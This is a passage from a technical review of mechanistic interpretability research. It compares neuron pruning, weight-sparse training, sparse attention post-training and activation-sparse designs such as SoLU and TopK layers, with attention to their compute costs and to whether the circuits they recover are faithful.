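A computation is harder to follow when it involves more neurons. Tigges and colleagues studied this in a mixture-of-experts model, which selects blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. The selected experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations (about 7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would be a rise of 0.058, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.94.

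*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this result comes from a single model, and that Tigges and colleagues left the model's shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. With the shared expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If they had ranked all of these neurons together, they would have had to keep 12% for the same rise in loss.

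inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep on each token to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they run all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was much higher. The same happened in the other families.

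| Dense family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to examine the 286,000 neurons in the first row for a single token. Automated tools are faster, but they would also have to work out how the neurons interact, and 20 times as many neurons means about 400 times as many pairs that might interact.

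These figures may exaggerate how quickly the problem grows. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms, and the pruned model has to preserve finer distinctions. In a loss-matched comparison, the analyst would prune the large model until it predicted only as well as the small one. The pruned model might then need far fewer neurons, but the analyst would no longer be studying the abilities that made the large model better.

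inneratom-ai also questions how selective neurons in mixture-of-experts models really are. In these models, a component called the router chooses which experts process each token. An expert's neurons look selective, with their strongest activations on only a few distinct tokens, when researchers test them on the tokens that the router sends. But in two models, neurons looked almost as selective when the group replaced the router with a standard method for clustering similar tokens. Much of the selectivity there came from sorting the tokens in advance. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

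Pruning measures how much there is to read, but not whether each surviving neuron is readable. The group plans to study Cammarata's 90% estimate separately.

### Can anyone read the connections?

An analyst studying one behaviour needs only the neurons that matter for it. Many researchers had assumed that circuits built from neurons could not be small, so they used sparse autoencoders instead. These are separate networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse and faithful as circuits built from these features. This is evidence that an ordinary network's computations can be read from its neurons, at least for one behaviour at a time.

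Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns of connection into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for "tornado". Some others were polysemantic, but the model could use the surrounding circuit to separate their meanings.

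In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) set a higher standard. They wanted a description of a network's connections that holds for every input, like a program's source code. They trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters so that they could measure the effects of individual connections.

In this model, each input token directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096) of these direct effects. They all pass through a residual stream that is only 256 numbers wide, so the model has two tables of 4,096 × 256 weights, one to write to the stream and one to read from it. Together the tables have about 2.1 million weights, which is too few to set every effect independently, so getting some effects right makes others wrong.

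Turner and colleagues call the effect of one unit on another a virtual weight. Interference weights are the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful. For instance, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. An analyst who looked for the largest connections would find one that only makes predictions worse.

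To cover the whole model, the researchers replaced its 1,024 MLP neurons with 4,096 features that are usually easier to interpret. Listing every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs took about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times as many as the model has parameters. They scored these in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions:

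effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a).

Here a lists the amounts the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Varₚ(a) is their variance, weighted by the model's probabilities p. If a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token, the variance is 0.25 when the model gives that token a probability of one half, but about 0.000001 when the probability is one in a million. The "utions" weight was large but had little effect because other parts of the model had already made "utions" very unlikely.

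The other score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is negative if the model predicts better without it.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the model's 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1%, which is roughly the original parameter count, made the model much worse. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average, which implies about 158 million in the whole model. An estimated 2.43% of the weights would retain 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters.

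Even with fairly readable units, the complete computation in this tiny model takes longer to write out than its list of parameters. A different choice of units might shorten it. For example, if the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech, one rule about word endings could replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. Turner and colleagues think finding better units is more promising than finding better ways to prune. Their features were also imperfect, since several were polysemantic, and the model was still improving when they stopped training it.

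Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests why neurons might be readable even when their connections are tangled. In well-trained models with little spare capacity, Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because using it in both places would create too much interference and the residual stream needs compression much more. inneratom-ai's figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all sharing a residual stream a few thousand numbers wide.

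If Linsefors is right, most neurons are readable already, so training a model to have more readable ones may achieve little. Reducing the number of connections or the interference between them would be more useful. But it could also limit the model more, because the model would lose some of the compression that lets so many neurons communicate through such a narrow stream.

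## What does it cost to train a model with few connections?

If the connections in an ordinary network are harder to read than its neurons, one remedy is to train a network with far fewer connections. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the project, explains that setting weights to zero is a simple way to be sure a model has no interference weights, and describes the expense of training such models as a "terrible cost".

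### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with eight layers, on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code. Each training step has two parts. First, a standard optimiser called AdamW adjusts every weight, including those that are currently zero. Then the procedure keeps the k largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

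W ← TopK(W + ΔW),

where ΔW is AdamW's adjustment. Suppose a table has four weights, 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and k is 2. If AdamW changes them to 0.8, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the procedure keeps 0.8 and 0.3, so the third connection replaces the second. A zero weight can therefore come back, but only if a single adjustment makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise survive. If it falls short, it starts again from zero at the next step.

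The models start dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The researchers also raise the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, in proportion to 1/√L₀, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights. A model with a hundredth as many nonzero weights gets a learning rate ten times as high.

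The model keeps one dense part, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. These 4.2 million numbers are easy to interpret because each one concerns a single pair of tokens. Including them lowers the loss and frees the sparse weights to represent less obvious patterns.

### Searching for a circuit

To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some Python code. One is the string-closing task. In another, the model decides whether to follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`, which depends on whether the code defined it as a set or a string.

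For each task, they search for the smallest circuit that still performs well. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, the individual numbers that attention heads work with, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node i has an adjustable number τᵢ that determines whether it stays:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ if τᵢ > 0, and the average value of xᵢ otherwise.

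The search adjusts these numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps. The optimiser has no slope to follow when a switch is either on or off, so the researchers use the slope of a smooth curve instead. They stop at a task loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 0.86 for the correct answer. They run the search 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings.

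Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, but freezing the circuit severely damaged that performance.

The researchers also worked out three of the simplest-looking circuits by hand, which took about a working day each. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Someone might be able to trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses six components, but they have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

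### What sparsity does to the loss

Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Training on more text also improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger, so a model's legibility depends on how long it trains as well as on its design.

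| Change | Held fixed | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights | Total weights, including zeros | Higher | Smaller |
| Greater width | Nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Model design | Lower | Usually larger |

Gao and colleagues compared losses on individual tokens to check whether sparse models lacked a particular skill in a way that the average loss wouldn't show. They found that sparse and dense models mostly have high losses on the same tokens. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights. Sparse models therefore don't seem to have a distinctive weakness in predicting Python, though the comparison provides little evidence about abilities that models of this size don't have.

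Widening a model to recover the loss means storing many more weights, most of them zero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion entries in its weight matrices. Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They would eventually like to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. If that model needed 175 billion nonzero weights at the same sparsity, its matrices would have 175 trillion entries.

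### Where the extra compute goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. They doubt that anyone will train frontier models directly this way. But the estimate combines several sources of inefficiency, only some of which concern the algorithms a sparse model can learn.

The biggest problem is probably hardware. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units called tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers, including any zeros. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 has about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768. If a sparse model needs about as many nonzero weights as a dense model has weights, it therefore takes about 1,000 times as many operations per token. That would be enough to explain the top of the range, but this is only a rough check because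 the models vary in sparsity.

Other parts of the chip can skip zeros, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Judging by those speeds alone, skipping zeros should be faster when fewer than about 6% of weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster below about 1%. Tensor cores can also exploit zeros that follow a regular pattern, two in every group of four, but this at most doubles their speed. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match the efficiency of dense hardware, because it would need extra space for wiring to bring each weight to the right place.

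For each table of weights, a training step involves three large multiplications: one computes the layer's output, one passes the error signal back to earlier layers, and one works out how every weight should change. The first two can skip zero weights. The third can't in the current method, which uses the proposed change for every zero weight to decide which ones to make nonzero again. In a dense network the three take about the same amount of arithmetic, so even if the first two took no time, training would be only about three times as fast. A finished model needs only the first multiplication, so better software could speed up running sparse models much more than training them.

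AdamW also stores two running averages for every weight, even those set to zero, and discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues think researchers can solve these problems, perhaps by waiting many steps between choices of which weights to make nonzero again. They chose to experiment quickly rather than rebuild their training software, so their estimate includes some avoidable waste.

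Optimisation also wastes compute because it leaves some neurons dead, meaning they never activate but still take up hardware time. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving each neuron with at least four nonzero weights, but this raised the loss. The rule for reviving weights may also help explain why training explores patterns of connections poorly, since a useful connection that needs several steps to grow is reset to zero after each one.

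Milder sparsity has much less effect on the loss. In *The Journey Matters* (2025), Jin, Humayun and colleagues trained language models that started dense and lost between 20% and 80% of their weights during training. They compared each one with a dense model trained on the same amount of text, whose size matched the sparse model's average number of weights during training. The two reached similar losses, although the finished sparse model had fewer nonzero weights. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) reports that sparsity changes the relationship between size and loss mainly by a constant factor, which suggests that the disadvantage doesn't grow as models get larger. But Jin and colleagues' sparsest models kept one weight in five, 200 times the proportion in the sparsest OpenAI models. Their compute figures also exclude the zeroed weights, although their software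 still processed them.

Sparsity could also limit what a model can express. At a fixed size it clearly does, because the model has fewer weights to set. The limit mostly disappears if the sparse model is made larger so that it has as many nonzero weights as the dense one. For example, the layers of a sparse network of width 32,000 have about 1,000 times as many weights as those of a dense network of width 1,000. If one in 1,000 of those weights can be nonzero, the sparse network can hold an exact copy of the dense network's layers in one corner of each weight matrix, with zeros everywhere else. The matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back are an exception. They grow only 32-fold, so the same limit leaves each token with about 32 nonzero weights instead of 1,000.

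The copied layers would be just as tangled as the original, so training also has to spread the connections thinly across many neurons. Even Gao and colleagues' models remain partly tangled, and for more complex tasks a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other uses. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful, or that their models, thousands of neurons wide, are still too narrow. If superposition is fundamentally useful, removing what remains would increase the loss no matter how good the hardware became.

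### Do the models really use these circuits?

The 16-fold figure depends on the search finding circuits the model uses. A search through thousands of nodes might instead assemble a new mechanism from parts that do something else in the full model. A researcher who repeated the work with models trained on short, simple stories found evidence that this happens.

The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

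But the search also succeeded on a task that made no sense. In the real task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Rita went home," and has to continue with the right pronoun. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There is no reason to expect the full model to make these predictions, yet the search found a circuit that gave the "correct" word a probability above 95%. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. A faithful method should have failed on the nonsense task.

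Some nodes also changed roles. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate which kind of sentence it was. In another case, the full model used an attention head to find the name earlier in the text. After pruning, the head attended equally to every word and got the right answer because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names, so the pruned circuit doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

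A third test used sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits got almost everything wrong when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

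These failures have at least two likely causes. One is that the search freezes thousands of nodes at once, so it can choose a set whose effects happen to cancel out. Another is that transformers rescale their activations to a standard overall size. With most nodes gone, the activations shrink and rescaling amplifies whatever remains, so a few nodes with a weak influence in the full model can determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another. A more promising idea is to test a circuit by removing many different subsets of the other nodes, including subsets chosen to make it fail.

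Unlike the original, the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, but would have required around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The researcher also stressed that the results are evidence against the search method and reveal little about sparse training itself. The replication used the same search on sparse and dense models, so a better search might still find smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, but this would need to be tested.

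Gao and colleagues have evidence that at least one of their circuits is real. They used their account of the bracket-counting circuit to predict which inputs would fool the model, and those inputs did fool the unpruned model. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which the supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other pieces of text instead of being fixed at their averages.

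Comparisons between circuits can be just as fragile. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models to choose steps in simple logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero seemed to use many of the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. A claim that sparsity changed or preserved an algorithm could depend on a minor choice in the analysis.

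### Reading one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid the search altogether by asking whether individual weights make sense across all the text a model handles. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated way to do this. The researchers delete one weight and see where the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applies and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

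recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_deleted − L_full).

L_full is the loss with the weight in place, L_deleted is the loss without it, and L_rule is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies. If deleting a weight raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 1 unit, recovery is 90%. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 75% where the rule applies and at most 25% everywhere else. The rule can cover at most half the text, which excludes rules that work only because they apply almost everywhere.

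By this measure, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense models. A later version of the analysis put the sparse figure at 12–31%. It also repeated the test on ten separate samples of text, and the dense figure fell to nearly zero when a weight had to score reliably above chance to count as interpretable. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change how the models ranked.

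The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no rule. Some of those weights may have a role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express, so the true share of interpretable weights could be higher. Cammarata found most neurons readable in a much larger dense model. That finding and the dense result here could both hold for the same network, because a neuron can be readable even if its individual weights are not.

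### Making an existing model sparser

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried starting from a trained dense model. Just deleting its smallest weights may not help much. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), researchers removed 70% of the weights from a trained image model. Its circuits then contained fewer weights, as expected, but a larger share of the network's units, so the computation had not become more concentrated.

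A more successful method continues training and lets the model reorganise. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, the retitled version of the paper on removing attention connections, give each possible connection between two tokens a switch. The probability that the switch is on is σ(q·k), where q and k are lists of numbers that the attention head computes for the two tokens, and σ converts any number into a probability. Training then minimises

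the expected number of open connections, subject to loss ≤ τ.

The pressure to close connections increases while the loss is below the limit τ, and eases when the loss rises above it, until the model recovers.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Attention connections still active | Training on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 7 days |
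| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses, which were slightly above the original losses, so the models got a little worse. A rise of 0.04 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token to about 96% of its previous value. The sparse version of OLMo largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with passages of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of another model was as good as a dense one at finding information buried in the text.

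The passages given to GPT-2 were 64 tokens long, so a head with 0.22% of its connections active uses far fewer than one connection per token. The circuits for specific tasks had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, while the original needed 61.

The penalty is so much smaller partly because the constraint is much weaker. It limits which tokens exchange information but leaves the weights dense, so the MLP neurons and the weight matrices inside each attention head can be as tangled as before. This method also has the faithfulness problem, since the researchers tried replacing removed components with zeros and with average values, then reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

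The sparse model may also differ from the one people wanted to understand. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important attention heads for two tasks in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2, only about 40–50% were the same. They consider this a natural result of reorganising the model. The difference doesn't matter if a developer plans to replace the original with the sparse model. But if the original stays in use, a circuit found in the sparse version may reach the same answer in a different way than the original does.

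*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) works on one behaviour at a time. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections between heads and layers, then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. It accepts a cut only if accuracy on the behaviour stays within five percentage points of the original and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5% (a rise in loss of about 0.05). Across four behaviours and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those found by the best standard search on unchanged models. Without retraining, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search.

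One can also rewrite a model's weights in a sparser form while leaving its behaviour nearly unchanged. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense table W as the product of two sparse tables, W ≈ AB. This creates intermediate units, each of which connects to a few inputs and a few outputs. They tested the method on single tables in models with up to 27 billion parameters. For equally accurate replacements, it needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods did and produced circuits with fewer connections. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 at once, the small errors accumulated, and they had to retrain the nonzero values to correct them.

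## What does it cost to let only a few neurons fire at once?

A developer can also leave a network's connections alone and limit how many neurons are active on each token, which should discourage polysemantic neurons. A dense layer can represent a feature as a faint pattern across 50 neurons, each of which is also part of many other patterns. A layer limited to eight active neurons per token can't do this, so each of the eight has to contribute something useful by itself.

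If superposition is valuable, letting only a few neurons fire at once should make a network of a given width predict less well. Published results range from substantially worse predictions to slightly better ones, depending on how strictly each design limits activity and which ordinary model it is compared with.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made an early attempt at Anthropic. In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's activation depends only on its own weighted sum of inputs. In a layer of softmax linear units (SoLU), the neurons compete:

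SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)).

The fraction is the neuron's share of the total. If four neurons have sums of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a share of about 0.95, so its activation is about 3.8. If all four have a sum of 1, each gets a share of one quarter and an activation of 0.25. A feature that relies on one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons becomes much weaker.

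SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. The researchers then followed SoLU with layer normalization, a standard operation that subtracts the average activation and rescales the results to a fixed overall size. With layer normalization, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. They did about as well as ordinary models on most benchmarks, but were better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

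To measure legibility, some of the authors spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading passages that strongly activated it without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. They rated 60 neurons per model, so this last increase was from about 20 neurons to 25, which could easily be due to chance.

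The normalization may have recovered the lost performance by undoing part of the restriction. Suppose the four sums are 1, 1, −1 and −1. SoLU reduces them to about 0.44, 0.44, −0.06 and −0.06, which look negligible next to an activation of 3.8. Normalization then turns them back into 1, 1, −1 and −1, and turns the activations from the first example into about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Both patterns then have the same overall size, so the rest of the network can use either. The researchers interpreted activations from before the normalization, where the spread-out pattern is easy to miss.

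If the models did use such patterns, this is an early case of relocation, but the evidence is only suggestive. Performance recovered when the models regained a way to use superposition, but the researchers had added the normalization to improve training, which could explain some of the recovery. They also looked at a range of neurons and had the impression that weak activations fitted a neuron's apparent role less well after normalization. One author checked this by sorting about 1,000 examples for one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. But the author knew which examples came from which stage, and we can't tell from one neuron how much of the model's performance depended on hidden features. A stronger test would set the weak activations to zero throughout the model and measure how much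 the loss rose.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their legibility measure, because a neuron can be monosemantic when strongly active and polysemantic otherwise. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes the same pattern in neurons from newer models. These neurons' strongest activations can be as monosemantic as those of a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer using sparse features, but the neurons are polysemantic over a broader range of activations.

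### Exchanging width for sparsity

A stricter design removes the weaker activations altogether. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used MLP layers of the form

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where V_in and V_out are tables of weights and TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Rescaling can't bring back an activation that is exactly zero, which closes the route that SoLU may have left open. The attention layers and the residual stream are still dense, though, so some computation could move there instead.

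The researchers trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model's residual stream was 256 numbers wide. Its MLP layers had M × 256 neurons, with M ranging from 1 to 64, and either 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons or no limit. The final loss L approximately followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015).

Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the predicted loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. Widening these models reduces the loss slowly, so M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, to cancel this 3% rise. Given the uncertainty in the two exponents, the factor could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.0.

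For M = 32 and K = 8, the fit predicts a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the size of the effect of reducing K from 64 to 8. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

The factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models. The difference is larger between a sparse model and an ordinary dense one, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to use sparsity at all. The model with M = 32 and K = 8 had about the same loss as a dense model with M = 4, so equal loss took eight times as many neurons. If we treat all 1,024 neurons in each of the dense model's layers as active, the fit implies a similar increase, with about 6.8 times the width needed to go from K = 1,024 to K = 8.

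The sparse model also does more arithmetic, even though only 8 of its 8,192 neurons per layer are active. It has to calculate all 8,192 weighted sums to find the eight largest, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token in each layer. The dense layer needs about 0.5 million for its whole calculation. Even if software skipped every zero after the selection, the sparse layer would still do about four times as much work as the dense one. This increase is far smaller than the 100- to 1,000-fold increase that Gao and colleagues estimated for weight sparsity, though the two estimates come from very different models.

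Very wide layers also had more dead neurons. With K = 8, 3.5% of neurons were dead at M = 32 and 22.9% at M = 64, even though the researchers regularly reset neurons that almost never fired. Doubling the width added only about 60% more working neurons. Some of the disadvantage at large widths may therefore come from training rather than from the limit on active neurons, and a better way to keep neurons in use might reduce it.

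### How much legibility does the extra width buy?

Korznikov and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of four models. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to classify 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Active neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
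| Dense, M = 1 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width as the sparse model) | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse, M = 32 | 8 | 0.866 |

Widening the dense model from M = 4 to M = 32 raised the score by 0.06, which is within the margins of error. Limiting how many neurons could be active at the same width raised it by another 0.20, well outside those margins, so most of the improvement came from sparsity. The test gave more weight to strong activations, but weak ones are less of a concern here than in SoLU models because TopK removes most of them.

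Small groups of neurons could also account for particular predictions. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a 98% probability. When the researchers set all but 11 neurons to zero, the model kept about 95% of that probability. When they removed just those 11, it kept about 20%. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the original probability, and the median among those 15 was 12.

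Some of these circuits were sufficient but not necessary. For a sentence ending in "looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left "mirror" with about 90% of its original probability, so the model evidently had other ways to reach the answer. The circuits also include only MLP neurons and leave all the attention layers running, so someone who understood the 12 neurons would still need to work out how information reached them from earlier words.

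### Two reports of little or no loss

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to models of up to about a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. It limited the hidden state that each layer passes to the next, rather than the neurons inside the MLP layers. Every layer except the last two could pass on only 64 active numbers, out of 1,024 or 2,048. The researchers phased in the limit over the first fifth of training, which helped the models learn.

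They conclude that accuracy is largely on par with that of ordinary models, but their results for 24-layer models don't support this. Perplexity in the table is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it works out what an ambiguous word refers to.

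| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | about 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Dense, width 1,024 | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% | 48.9% |
| TopK, width 1,024 | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 49.6% |
| Dense, width 2,048 | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% | 53.2% |
| TopK, width 2,048 | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 52.3% |

The TopK models match the dense ones on WinoGrande, where both do little better than guessing. On ARC-Easy, the dense models score clearly above chance, and the TopK models lose most of that advantage. The TopK models' higher perplexity corresponds to increases in loss of 0.24 and 0.22, so they give the correct token about 80% of the probability that the dense models do.

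An eight-layer TopK model of width 2,048 had a clearly worse perplexity than an equally wide dense model (12.3 versus 11.2), though it did better than a dense model half as wide (14.7). These perplexities are better evidence than the benchmark accuracies, which may be unreliable. In the paper's tables, some models with different settings and perplexities have identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, which suggests a mistake in copying or evaluation. If the accuracies are right, extra width improves perplexity more readily than accuracy. The TopK model scored only 34% on ARC-Easy, while the narrow dense model scored 50%, which would mean that the TopK model lacks a skill despite its lower average loss.

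*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can perform well with few active neurons, but its constraint is milder. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The researchers expanded the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296 and applied a ReLU. After training on 2.2 billion image–text pairs, only 0.66% of these numbers were active for a typical input, but that is still roughly 365, about half as many as in the ordinary embedding. The layers before the embedding also stayed dense.

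The sparse model averaged 75.6% accuracy across six image-classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for a dense model. But it did slightly worse on ImageNet, the best known of the six (77.1% against 78.0%), and at matching images with captions, where it ranked the right caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7% for the dense model. The researchers suspect that the sparse embedding mainly represents the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things.

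The extra width added 14% to the image network's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains came from these parameters or from sparsity. In smaller experiments, widening the embedding helped only when combined with the ReLU, and the ReLU without widening reduced accuracy. A TopK rule and a direct penalty on activations both did worse than the ReLU, possibly because they made the embedding very sparse from the start of training, whereas the ReLU let sparsity develop gradually.

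### Larger models and stronger baselines

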